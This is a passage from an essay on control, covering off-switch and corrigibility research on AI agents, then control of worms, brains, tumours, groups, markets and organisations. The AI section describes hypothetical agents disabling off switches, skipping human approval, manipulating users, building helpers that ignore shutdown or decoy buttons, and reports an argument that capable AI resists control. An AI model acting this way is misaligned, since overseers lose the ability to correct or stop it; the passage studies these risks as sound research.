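Keeping the robot permanently unsure doesn't solve the problem, because the robot would then be bad at choosing which actions to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from. They also note that the robot in their model can learn about the person's wishes only from her decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it could from them, and then decide for itself.

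Later papers have relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that deferring to an error-prone human is never the best choice for an agent with no uncertainty. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the human and the agent have different information, even a perfectly rational human may not be worth asking. For example, suppose a driver can see that a bridge has closed but can't explain this to the dispatcher in time. If the dispatcher would sensibly refuse most detours, the driver may do better not to ask.

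Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an agent may not want the information it would get by asking. The original proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to ask, because the answer might mislead it. Real agents also can't be certain of revising their beliefs correctly, because the exact calculation can be too slow for any computer.

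The agent may also misunderstand the answer. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Rob understands her perfectly, asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she says yes 90% of the time and the bookings she approves are worth 45 on average. If Rob confuses yes and no just 2% of the time, asking is worth only about 39.7, so he should book without asking.

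### What a person needs to be in control

In the off-switch game, the agent defers only when it expects that to be best. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, instead define how an agent must behave for a person to control its shutdown. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It chooses how to conduct the conversation, the user decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the chatbot decides whether to comply.

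Let *H* = 0 mean that she asks for shutdown, and *S* = 0 that the chatbot and any agents it has created shut down. *U* is the value of the result to her, with 0 as a neutral level, and *x* is everything she can observe. Carey and Everitt require three properties:

$$\text{Obedience: } P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$$

$$\text{Vigilance: } E[U \mid x] < E[U_{S=0} \mid x] \;\Rightarrow\; H=0$$

$$\text{Caution: } E[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$$

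Obedience means that the chatbot shuts down if she asks. The "do" extends this to requests she would not actually have made, for instance because the chatbot had talked her out of them. Vigilance means that she asks for shutdown whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and the chatbot must keep her vigilant. Caution means that stopping would not leave her below the neutral level on average. Without this condition, the chatbot could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant user would never ask it to stop.

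Together, these properties guarantee that the agent does the user no harm on average. The user asks the agent to stop whenever carrying on looks worse than stopping, the agent complies, and caution ensures that stopping is acceptable. The properties still allow some manipulation. Carey and Everitt concede that an agent could cure cancer while manipulating its user into giving it more computing power, because the overall result would still be good for her.

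An agent can also shut down at the right times without leaving anyone in control. Suppose the chatbot manipulates the user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, works out what she wants, and then does the opposite of what she asks. It shuts down exactly when it should, but it would still disobey her instructions if she came to care about having them followed. Carey and Everitt prove that an obedient agent that keeps the user vigilant will never do worse for her than shutdown would, even if her wishes change, as long as the change doesn't make her less vigilant. They also prove that no other kind of agent can guarantee this.

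Vigilance and caution both depend on what is good for the user, so the designer has to specify it. A designer who could do that could tell the agent to pursue the user's good directly, and would have much less need for instructions. Older methods avoid this requirement but have other weaknesses. Utility indifference, for example, compensates the agent for any utility it would lose by being shut down. But the agent then plans as if no shutdown request will ever come, and may build helpers that ignore such requests.

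### Ranking obedience first

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi makes obedience one of the agent's own goals and ranks it above the rest. The agent has five separate scores, which measure how well it defers to people, keeps its off switch accessible, tells the truth, limits its impact on the world and does its task, in that order of priority. The weights are so unequal that no gain on a lower score can make up for a loss on a higher one. With these weights, the robot gardener would ask about the tree no matter how sure it was. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also calls for values of this kind, which are "non-Archimedean" because no amount of one good can outweigh another.

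Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in an off-switch game where the human and the agent have different information. For agents that act over many steps and create other agents, Nayebi proves an upper limit on the probability of a violation, if the agent has learned each score with little error and plans almost perfectly. Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent that an attacker has modified, whether it will ever stop being corrigible, although the question is tractable over a limited number of steps.

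The strict ranking addresses Thornley's worry that an agent's dislike of interfering with the button might be too weak, but not the worry that this dislike might be too narrow. If the deference score does not account for decoy buttons, an agent could build one and still receive the maximum score.

### Systems without goals, and negotiation

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building systems that have no goals to protect. Its "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain its data and use them to give probabilistic answers to questions. It could assist scientists, or check the actions that an AI agent proposes and block those too likely to cause harm. Its training would have a single best solution, and more computing power would bring it closer to that solution. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect it to become safer as it becomes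 more accurate, whereas the argument against control implies that more capable systems will be harder to control.

Even a system that only answers questions can influence what it predicts. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking it about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. But its answers may then be wrong about the real world once people hear them and react. For example, a forecast of fuel demand would be too low if it ignored the drivers who filled up because the forecast alarmed them.

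A more serious problem is that people often want a system to do things as well as explain them. A user who keeps asking for the best next step and carries out every answer has made the system part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that others may build agents anyway, which is one reason they want to use a Scientist AI as a safeguard. That safeguard would have to recognise harm in unfamiliar plans, the same difficulty Melo and colleagues face with their judge.

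In *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, Giuffrida (2026) recommends negotiating with AI systems instead of controlling them. She hypothesizes that intelligence requires problem-solving, problem-solving requires autonomy, and autonomous agents resist control. If so, trying to control more capable systems would provoke more strategic resistance, and people would do better to seek the systems' consent and offer shared incentives.

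An agent can probably be autonomous without resisting correction. A surgeon decides how to operate, but she will call off an operation if the patient withdraws consent. Similarly, an agent could have a lot of freedom in how it solves problems and still accept shutdown.

Bengio and colleagues point out that negotiation also relies on a balance of power. Suppose people and an agent can produce 10 units of something together, and the agent could produce 9 alone. It has no reason to accept less than 9. As the agent becomes more capable, people can expect less from any bargain unless they can still switch it off. They also need a way to make it keep its promises. Negotiation therefore seems more useful as an addition to control than as a replacement. The delivery company, for instance, gets much of its control by offering its drivers terms they want to accept.

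In *A New Control Problem?* (2023), the philosopher Sven Nyholm asks whether control over an agent is always good. People admire self-control, but most think it wrong to want complete control over another person. Nyholm argues that wanting complete control over a robot becomes more troubling the more the robot resembles a human being, if only because of what it symbolises. Control over some other forms of AI might count as a kind of self-control. Making an agent corrigible doesn't settle whether controlling it is good, since the agent would accept control only because its designers had made it that way.

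## Controlling living systems

Nobody designed worms, brains or tumours to accept correction, so they are a good test of whether the limits on control also hold outside engineering. Biologists have tried to control living systems at every level from single neurons to evolving populations, often with only a rough idea of how those systems work.

### Wiring and control

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Biologists have an almost complete map of the connections between them, but *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* notes that exactly how this wiring produces behaviour is still unresolved. In *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*, Yan, Vértes and colleagues (2017) used Kalman's idea of controllability to predict which neurons the worm needs in order to respond to a gentle touch.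 They treated the touch-sensitive neurons as the inputs and 95 muscles as the outputs.

A signal can reach every muscle without being able to control each one independently. Suppose one neuron drives two muscles and always sends the first a signal twice as strong as the one it sends the second. The first muscle then always responds twice as much, so no input can contract one without the other. For the same reason, signals that pass through four neurons can independently control at most four muscles. Yan and colleagues found that even in a healthy worm, only 89 of the 95 muscles were independently controllable.

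One neuron, PDB, had no known role in movement. Signals to one group of seven muscles pass through five neurons, including PDB, so the worm can control five of the seven muscles independently. Without PDB, signals still reach all seven muscles, but through only four neurons, so the worm can control only four independently. A similar calculation for the six DD neurons, which biologists had thought were wired in much the same way, showed that DD04, DD05 and DD06 were necessary and the other three were dispensable. Yan and colleagues then killed single neurons with a laser and compared the worms' movements with those of worms given a sham procedure.

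| Neuron removed | Should movement change? | Number of worms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | Yes | 43 | Fewer deep turns towards the belly |
| DD02 | No | 52 | No clear change |
| DD03 | No | 21 | No clear change |
| DD04 | Yes | 18 | Less tail movement |
| DD05 | Yes | 48 | Less tail movement |

Normal worms make most of their deep turns towards the belly. Worms given the sham procedure made 81.9% of their deep turns that way, compared with 63.8% for worms without PDB. All five results agreed with the predictions, but the theory predicted only that movement would change, not how, so many kinds of abnormality would have supported it. Picking out the right members of a group of similar neurons was more impressive. But Yan and colleagues looked only for neurons that are necessary for control. Steering the muscles would also require dealing with the neurons' nonlinear behaviour, which the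 team's linear model leaves out.

Attempts to do the same for the human brain have been more controversial. *Controllability of structural brain networks* (Gu et al., 2015) modelled the connections between brain regions and gave each region two scores. Average controllability measures how well a region can steer the brain into many different states, and modal controllability measures how well it can steer the brain into states that are hard to reach. Both scores correlated strongly with the total strength of a region's connections, average controllability positively (0.91) and modal controllability negatively (−0.99).

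Tu, Rocha and colleagues challenged these results in *Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability* (2018). They found the same relationships in random networks with no biological resemblance to a brain, so the correlations probably reflect how the scores work rather than anything special about brains. Gu and colleagues had also reported that a single region could control the whole network. In an early version of their critique, Tu and colleagues applied the same methods to four datasets and always needed more than one region.

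This second disagreement is partly about numbers very close to zero. Suppose brain regions form a chain and each passes on a tenth of the signal it receives. To move a region ten links away by one unit, a controller would have to push the first region by ten billion units. The chain passes Kalman's test, but nobody could control it in practice. Gu and colleagues used a test that gives a number above zero for any controllable network. For the brain, the number was around 10<sup>−23</sup>. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, which isn't precise enough to reliably distinguish such a number from zero.

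Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett (2019) defended the approach, which they hope will help treat neurological and psychiatric disorders. The critics replied in *Brain Controllability* (2019) that this defence confirmed the need to go beyond the original method. Suweis (2019), one of the critics, calls the relationship between a network's complexity and its controllability an open question. For a doctor who wants to change a patient's brain activity, it hardly matters whether control from a single region is impossible or only requires an astronomically strong signal, because such a signal would be unusable.

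### Steering a worm with light

*Discovering neural policies to drive behaviour by integrating deep reinforcement learning agents* (Li, Kreiman and Ramanathan, 2024) describes steering worms without relying on the wiring diagram. The worms were genetically modified so that light could switch certain neurons on or off. A camera followed the worm, and three times a second a program set the light to on or off. The program's inputs were the target's location, the worm's positions over the past five seconds, and the angles of its head and body.

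The program learned by reinforcement learning to maximise a reward, in this case how much closer the worm had got to the target. Such programs can need thousands of hours of practice to play a video game well, but Li and colleagues had only five hours of recordings, taken while the light flashed at random. They created more examples by rotating and shifting the recorded tracks. Individual programs were still unreliable, so 20 or 30 of them voted on each decision.

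In one line of worms, earlier researchers had worked out a rule for when to switch on the light. The learned program got these worms to the target about as well as that rule did. Li and colleagues also tried the program on five other lines, which had different light-sensitive neurons and no known rule. In four of these lines, worms guided by the program got closer to the target than worms without it. Each test lasted ten minutes, with ten tests per condition.

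Each choice between on and off supplies at most one bit, so a ten-minute test gave the program at most 1,800 bits to steer an animal with 302 neurons. That was enough because the goal was coarse and the worm produced the crawling movements itself. The same programs also helped worms find food in surroundings not included in their training. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the worm and program cooperated, rather than the program driving the worm like a soft robot.

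### Setting the activity of neurons

Controlling particular neurons, by contrast, is a very detailed goal. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, did this in monkeys using only pictures. They used an artificial neural network, trained to recognise objects, as a model of the monkey's visual system. With this model, they designed images to push the activity of chosen sites in V4, a middle stage of visual processing, beyond its natural level. On average, these images made the sites about 40% more active than natural images did. The method could also raise one site's activity while largely sparing its neighbours.

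In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues went further along the visual pathway and made much subtler changes. On the first day, they recorded the responses of about ten sites to natural images. Overnight, they fitted the model to those responses and used it to alter a new set of images slightly. The next day, they showed the monkey the original and altered versions. One site fired between 54 and 294 times a second for the originals but averaged 514 for the altered versions, although the two looked almost the same to people.

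Gaziv and colleagues also tested more complicated targets, which required changing several sites together in chosen proportions. The intended change averaged 2.7 units, where one unit is roughly the normal variation in a site's response from image to image. Unintended changes averaged about 1.1 units for single images. Averaging the changes over many images first roughly halved that figure, because many of the side effects cancelled out. The model predicted fairly well which targets would be easiest to reach, but it overestimated how far the neurons would move. It also predicted that no single alteration would work on every image, so each image needed its own.

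The model isn't a theory that a person can read and understand, but Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity* quotes a remark that it is useful whether or not anyone understands how it works. Researchers can even do without a model of the neuron by using feedback control. In the experiments reported in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, a search program proposes images, scores them by the neuron's firing rate, and uses the scores to choose the next batch.

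None of these experiments controlled what the monkeys did. The method also works only while a monkey keeps its eyes on the screen, so a controller who can set the activity of its neurons very precisely still depends on its cooperation.

### Steering evolution

A population of viruses or cancer cells can adapt without any of its members learning anything. *Steering and controlling evolution* (Michael Lässig, Ville Mustonen and Armita Nourmohammad, 2023) reviews attempts to control this process. Some researchers want a population to evolve something useful, such as a better enzyme, while others want to stop it from evolving resistance to a drug or vaccine.

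Lässig and colleagues distinguish feedback control from pre-emptive control, which acts on a forecast of how the population will evolve. The immune system relies on feedback. It makes an enormous variety of antibodies, and the cells whose antibodies fit an invader multiply. Health agencies have to choose the strains for a flu vaccine months before the winter, so they must forecast which strains will spread. Pre-emptive control can achieve more when evolution is more predictable.

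Acting on a forecast can also make it less accurate. If a vaccine works well against the strain that forecasters expected, that strain infects fewer people, and other strains gain an advantage. The virus population needs neither a self-model nor information about the forecast to have this effect.

Cancer treatment faces a similar problem. A tumour often contains a few cells that are already resistant to the drug before treatment starts. A high dose kills the sensitive cells and leaves the resistant ones with more space and nutrients. Adaptive therapy instead keeps enough sensitive cells alive to compete with the resistant ones. The doctor pauses treatment when the tumour has shrunk and resumes it when the tumour has grown back.

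A simple model shows how this could help. Suppose crowding slows the growth of resistant cells, so that their growth rate is

$$r\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right)$$

where *N* is the size of the whole tumour, *K* is the largest size it can reach, and *r* is the growth rate with no competition. Let *K* be 100, let the resistant cells start at 1, and let them double every month if nothing crowds them. If the drug kills all the sensitive cells at once, the resistant cells reach 50 after about 6.6 months. If the doctor keeps the tumour between 50 and 100, with an average of 75, they grow at a quarter of the full rate and take about 23 months. But this works only if the patient can safely live with a tumour of that size and the sensitive cells really do hold back the others.

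Jingsong Zhang, Robert Gatenby and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in men with advanced prostate cancer taking the drug abiraterone. The researchers tracked the cancer by measuring PSA, a protein in the blood. They stopped the drug when PSA fell below half its pre-treatment level and restarted it when PSA returned to the full pre-treatment level. The table compares these men with others who met the trial's requirements but chose standard dosing.

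| | Adaptive therapy | Standard dosing |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 16 |
| Median time until the cancer progressed | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |

The men on adaptive therapy were off abiraterone for an average of 46% of their time in the trial. Four of them were still stable after 53 to 70 months, whereas the cancer had progressed in everyone on standard dosing.

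These differences are large, but the trial was small and not randomised. Men who chose an experimental treatment may have differed from those who declined it, for example in their general health, and that could account for some of the gap. The trial is encouraging but does not establish how much adaptive therapy extends life. The therapy also delayed resistance in most patients but did not prevent it.

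Cancer treatment is relevant to the argument that selection will eventually defeat any controller. Selection defeats a doctor who tries to kill every cancer cell, because the treatment favours the cells she can't kill. With adaptive therapy, she tries only to limit the tumour's size, and competition between the cells helps her do this.

### Bodies that repair themselves

Whole bodies resist some interventions in a more organised way. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) uses a definition of intelligence attributed to the psychologist William James, reaching a fixed goal by variable means, and applies it to groups of cells as well as to animals with brains. For example, eight to ten cells usually form the wall of a newt's kidney tubule. If experimenters enlarge the cells by giving them extra copies of the genome, fewer cells build a tubule of the same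 size. If the cells are enormous, a single cell bends round to form the tubule.

Just making the cells bigger therefore wouldn't produce a bigger tubule. Similarly, a barium solution quickly destroys the heads of planarian flatworms, but the worms then grow new heads that work in barium. Opening a window to cool a room runs into the same problem, because the thermostat turns up the heating. It's easier to change the temperature setting and let the thermostat adjust the heating.

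Levin's laboratory seems to have found something like such a setting in planarians. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues cut out the middle of each worm and briefly treated that piece with a chemical that disrupts electrical communication between cells. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end. Most of the others grew into normal-looking worms. When the researchers later cut the normal-looking worms in plain water, about a quarter of the new pieces grew two heads.

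The treatment had lastingly changed the worms' body plan without changing their genes. Even in worms that looked normal, the change showed up in the pattern of voltages across their cells. Durant and colleagues could also restore the usual body plan by changing the electrical state back, without specifying how to build a brain or where to put the eyes.

This is strong evidence that a simple signal can have a large and organised effect, but the experimenters had limited control over it. They couldn't choose which pieces would grow two heads. A laboratory that treated 20 pieces would get at least one two-headed worm about 99.7% of the time, since the chance that all 20 fail is 0.75<sup>20</sup>, but it would usually fail if it needed a particular piece to grow two heads. The signal also selected a structure that the cells could already build, and the experiment gives no evidence that a similar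 signal could make them build a wing.

### From rewiring to reasons

In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), Levin generalises from cases like these and arranges systems by their persuadability, from those that people can change only by rebuilding them to those that respond to rational argument.

| System | How to change its behaviour | What the system does for the controller |
|---|---|---|
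| Mechanical clock | Alter its parts | Nothing |
| Thermostat | Change its setting | Decides when to heat |
| Dog | Reward or punish it | Works out which movements bring the reward |
| Person | Give reasons | Works out what follows from them and what to do |

Levin claims that more capable systems need less detailed intervention. A dispatcher can divert a driver by telling her that the bridge is closed, without specifying a new route or how to move her hands on the wheel. Getting the same change by rewiring her brain would require knowledge that nobody has. The claim fits what riders and dog trainers achieve, and it conflicts with the premise that controlling a complex agent requires understanding how it works.

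But a message as short as "The bridge is closed" produces a sensible detour only because the driver already has a map, a destination and a wish to get there. The dispatcher saves effort by relying on her abilities and goals, so he can most easily steer her towards things she can already do and has some reason to want.

The more serious weakness of persuasion is that an agent who responds to reasons can also reject them. The driver may have heard that the bridge has reopened, or she may think that the dispatcher is lying. If she took the detour regardless of what he said or what she knew, she would be obeying a signal rather than weighing a reason. Persuasion can therefore take little effort and still be unreliable, and only reliable influence counts as control. The dispatcher also can't stop others from using the same method, so a thief with a good story may persuade the driver too.

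People can combine persuasion with cruder methods. A company can explain a rule to its drivers, pay them to follow it, and lock the vans at night. Someone who responds to reasons also responds to rewards and physical barriers, though she may be better than a dog at getting around them.

### Which limits carry over

The need for independent routes is the result that carries over most directly to living systems. Yan and colleagues used it to correctly predict what would happen when a worm lost a neuron. The information limits on control also apply, but control often fails for other reasons. If a tumour doubles every month, the data-rate theorem requires a little more than one bit of feedback a month to keep its size within bounds. A monthly blood test that placed the tumour in one of eight size ranges would supply up to three bits. Treatment usually fails because the remaining cells no longer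 respond to the drug.

The PSA blood test roughly tracks the size of the whole tumour but doesn't show how many of its cells are resistant, so two tumours with the same reading may respond very differently to the next dose. In control theory terms, the tumour's state isn't fully observable from PSA alone, although its response to treatment gives the doctor further clues.

The paradox of the agent that defies a forecast applies only partly to worms and viruses. They can't understand a forecast, so they can't decide to prove it wrong, but they can still change in response to what the forecaster does, as the flu virus does under vaccination. People can both defy a forecast deliberately and change in response to the forecaster's actions.

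The halting problem is at most an analogy here. Biologists don't need a method that gives the right answer for every possible organism, and a doctor choosing a dose needs to know only what one tumour is likely to do over the next few months. That may be very hard to predict, but the difficulty comes from noisy measurements, random mutations and missing knowledge, none of which plays any part in Turing's proof.

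## Controlling groups, markets and organisations

Companies, governments and campaigners often steer groups of people without controlling every member, much as a doctor can keep a tumour small without controlling any particular cell. They act through a few members or through conditions that affect everyone. Their success depends largely on how the members influence one another and respond to the steering.

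### How many members to drive

Suppose each member of a group has a state, such as an opinion on a numerical scale, and a map shows who influences whom. A controller sends signals to some members, and the influence spreads from there. In 2011 Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási showed how to find the smallest number of separate signals needed to control everyone's state. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains the method, which requires the map but not the strength of each influence.

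The method looks for a maximum matching, the largest set of arrows in which no two start at the same member and no two end at the same member. Members at the end of a chosen arrow are matched. The others are driver nodes, and each needs a signal of its own. If there are *N* members and the largest set has |*M*\*| arrows, the number of drivers is

$$N_D = \max(N - |M^*|,\ 1)$$

In a chain of four people, each person influences only the next. All three arrows can be in the set, so one driver is enough (4 − 3 = 1). Suppose each person passes on what they heard the day before. If a controller sends the first person one signal a day for four days, then on the fourth day each person holds a different one of the four signals.

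Suppose a boss influences three workers who don't influence one another. All three arrows start at the boss, so only one can be in the set, and the controller needs three drivers (4 − 1 = 3), the boss and two of the workers. With a signal to the boss alone, the controller couldn't move one worker without moving the others, as with the worm's muscles. Starting with a well-connected member therefore makes sense if everyone should do the same thing, but not if each should do something different.

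In *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) objected that this count ignores what members do on their own. For example, animal populations shrink through deaths, and neurons return to a resting level. On the map, such behaviour is an arrow from a member to itself. Together, these arrows form a matching that covers every member, so the formula gives one driver for any network.

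Suppose a boss sends the same daily message to two workers, and the first keeps half of yesterday's enthusiasm while the second keeps none. If both start at 0, a message of strength 2 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday leaves the first worker at 1 and the second at 0, so the boss has changed one worker's enthusiasm without changing the other's. This wouldn't work if both kept the same fraction. If they kept 50% and 49%, the boss would need a message of strength 100 on Monday and −49 on Tuesday to get the same result, which no real boss could send.

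Cowan and colleagues don't believe that one signal is enough in practice. They take the result as a reason to ask how close a system is to being uncontrollable instead of counting drivers. A single signal may also need many points of contact. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) points out that the matching made of self-arrows connects the one signal to every node, though Cowan and colleagues show that the signal only has to be connected to a set of members from whom influence can reach everyone else. Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015) found in *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks* that the energy needed for control depends strongly on the number of drivers.

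Few controllers want to set everyone's state separately. *Target control of complex networks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2014) showed that the method for full control overestimates how many drivers a controller needs to steer only a chosen subset of a network. Many controllers want only a single choice from the whole group.

### Robots among cockroaches

Cockroaches like to rest together in the dark. In *Social Integration of Robots into Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-Organized Choices*, Halloy, Sempo and colleagues (2007) put groups of them in a circular arena a metre across with two shelters. Some groups had 16 cockroaches, and others had 12 cockroaches and 4 small robots. The robots were covered in filter paper soaked in cockroach scent, so the insects treated them like other cockroaches.

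A cockroach finds shelters by wandering at random. It stays longer under dark shelters and under those where other cockroaches are already present, so a shelter that attracts slightly more cockroaches tends to keep its lead. Robots placed among the cockroaches followed the same rule, except that in the main experiment they preferred the lighter of the two shelters. Groups without robots made a clear choice in 22 of 30 trials, and 27% of those choices were for the lighter shelter. Mixed groups chose the lighter shelter 61% of the time.

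A quarter of the group had therefore reversed the whole group's usual choice, without any signal to most of its members. But the robots also stayed longer where the cockroaches were, and in the other 39% of cases they ended up in the dark with the cockroaches. The robots had a lot of influence, but not enough to guarantee the result of any one trial.

A robot that tries to lead a group while ignoring its members might lose its followers. *Bidirectional interactions facilitate the integration of a robot into a shoal* (Papaspyros, Bonnet and colleagues, 2019) describes a robotic lure designed to gain the acceptance of zebrafish by alternating between obeying the shoal's decisions and disobeying them.

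### Tipping a convention

People can have much more influence by refusing to compromise, at least when the group only wants to agree on something. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members met in random pairs, and both partners proposed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. They saw only their partner's choice and didn't know how large the group was.

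Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name, whatever their partners did.

| Confederates' share of the group | Groups | Result among the other members |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 5 | On average, 6% used the new name in the final round |
| 25% to 31% | 5 | A majority adopted the new name in every group |

The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the minority that failed.

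The change can be so abrupt because a small increase in the share of people using the new name can make others much more likely to switch. Suppose people remember their last 12 partners and switch if at least 7 of them used the new name. If 15% of the group uses it, a given person has about a 0.07% chance of switching. If 25% uses it, the chance is about 1.4%, roughly twenty times higher. Each person who switches then makes it more likely that others will.

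Centola and colleagues stress that 25% isn't a universal figure. In their model, the threshold is higher when people have longer memories. Their subjects also had no reason to care which name won, whereas people may be attached to an established custom. And in a country of 50 million people, reaching 25% would mean recruiting 12.5 million people and keeping them committed.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports a similar experiment with language models released in 2023 and 2024. Each group usually had 24 copies of one model. In each interaction, two copies each chose a letter, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each copy's prompt listed its last five interactions but did not mention a wider group. Groups reached a shared convention with all four models, and did so within about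 15 rounds with three of them.

Some letters won much more often than chance would predict, even when individual copies had no preference. With only Q and M available, copies of Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, which is statistically indistinguishable from even. This rose to 56.3% by the third interaction because the copies reacted differently to mirror-image histories. A copy that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, went on to choose M 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Testing a single copy with no history would not have revealed this bias.

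The researchers then added agents that always used the rival letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. Llama 3.1 switched from Q to M without any such agents. So a controller can't assume that a threshold found in one group holds for another, even if both play the same game.

### What the centre cannot know

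A naming game has one simple result that everyone can recognise, whereas an economy has millions of results, and the best choice for each person depends on circumstances that few others know about. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could collect all this knowledge. Much of it concerns a particular time and place, such as the knowledge that a machine is idle or that a lorry is about to return half empty, and it would be lost in the statistics a planner receives.

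In Hayek's example, a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, so the price rises and people everywhere use less. They don't need to know why the price rose, and nobody has to work out who can most easily do without tin.

Hayek used this as an argument against central planning, but a government can also steer through prices. Suppose it wants three factories to save 20 tonnes of tin in total. Each could save up to 20 tonnes, at a cost of £100 per tonne in the first factory, £300 in the second and £500 in the third. If the government orders each to save a third of the total, the cost is

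$$\tfrac{20}{3} \times (100 + 300 + 500) = £6{,}000$$

If it instead taxes tin at £200 per tonne, saving tin is worthwhile only for the first factory, which saves all 20 tonnes for £2,000. The government doesn't need to know any factory's costs. It can raise the tax until total use has fallen far enough, which is feedback control with a single measurement.

Dispersed knowledge therefore limits control over details much more than control over totals. The government in this example can't decide which factory makes the saving unless it learns more about the factories. Prices also don't include everything a controller might want to know. The price of tin won't reflect the harm a mine does to a river if the mine doesn't have to pay for that harm.

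### When people respond to the policy

A government that steers by past statistics may find that its own policy changes them. In the 1960s, many economists thought that a country could have lower unemployment if it accepted higher inflation, because the two had moved in opposite directions for decades. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps replied that inflation reduces unemployment only when it takes people by surprise. A simple version of their argument, in percentages, is

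$$\text{unemployment} = 5 - 0.5 \times (\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

If people expect 2% inflation and get 4%, unemployment falls from 5% to 4%. The fall is temporary, because after a few years people expect 4% inflation and ask for higher wages. Unemployment then returns to 5%, while inflation stays at 4%. An official who looks only at records from before expectations changed might wrongly conclude that 4% inflation will always keep unemployment at 4%.

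Robert Lucas made this into a general criticism in 1976. A statistical relationship between a policy and its results partly reflects how people have adapted to past policies, so it may not hold under a new one. This can happen even if nobody publishes a prediction, unlike the case of a forecast that changes what it forecasts. Lucas wanted economists to model people's aims and constraints, and to work out from those how they would respond to a new policy. For the same reason, the rider needed to know why her horse was shying once the vet had treated its back.

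The critique is weaker when a policy stays close to what people are used to, since they have little reason to change their habits. Controllers can also use people's expectations. If workers and shops believe that a central bank will keep inflation near 2%, they tend to set wages and prices accordingly, which makes the target easier to hit. Such control has limits. In 2022, British inflation went above 11% despite the Bank of England's 2% target.

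Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had noticed a related problem in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. Goodhart's law is that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. People often simplify this to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

For example, in 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi paid the public for killing rats and accepted a tail as proof. According to the historian Michael Vann, officials then began to see live rats without tails. Catchers were cutting off the tails and letting the rats go, presumably to let them breed. Health inspectors also found people raising rats for the bounty. Before the scheme, a severed tail had been good evidence of a dead rat, because nobody had a reason to cut tails off live ones.

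The measure failed because producing tails was easier than reducing the number of rats. Paying only for whole dead rats would have stopped the first trick but not the second. A count of the rats still living in the sewers would have been much harder to fake, but it wouldn't have shown whom to pay. Goodhart's law is therefore most troublesome when a controller has to reward individuals for a result she can measure only for the whole group.

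### Governing by delegation

Managers face Hayek's problem on a smaller scale. Head office doesn't know about a blocked street or a customer who is never at home before six, and it couldn't send instructions in time if it did. So it sets goals, offers rewards for meeting them and leaves other decisions to people who know more. As Chin and colleagues put it, control exists at different levels, and losing it at a lower level doesn't necessarily mean losing it at a higher one.

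Like parcels that might contain trackers, random checks can deter theft even if the company makes few of them. Suppose a driver could gain £50 by stealing a parcel, and losing her job would cost her £2,000. If the company checks one parcel in twenty and always catches a theft when it checks, her expected loss from stealing is £100, which is more than she would gain. The checks wouldn't deter a driver who never thought about the consequences or was leaving next week anyway.

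Delegation often fails because some parts of a job are easier to measure than others. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for the measured part can draw effort away from the rest. If a delivery company pays its drivers only for punctuality, they have a reason to throw fragile parcels over the gate. A fixed salary may then work better than a bonus, even though it gives the drivers less reason to hurry.

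The goals of different parts can also clash, which Chin and colleagues treat as a lack of horizontal alignment. Suppose the warehouse gets a bonus for sending out full vans and the drivers get one for arriving on time. Both goals serve the company, but the warehouse will hold vans back until they are full, which makes the drivers late.

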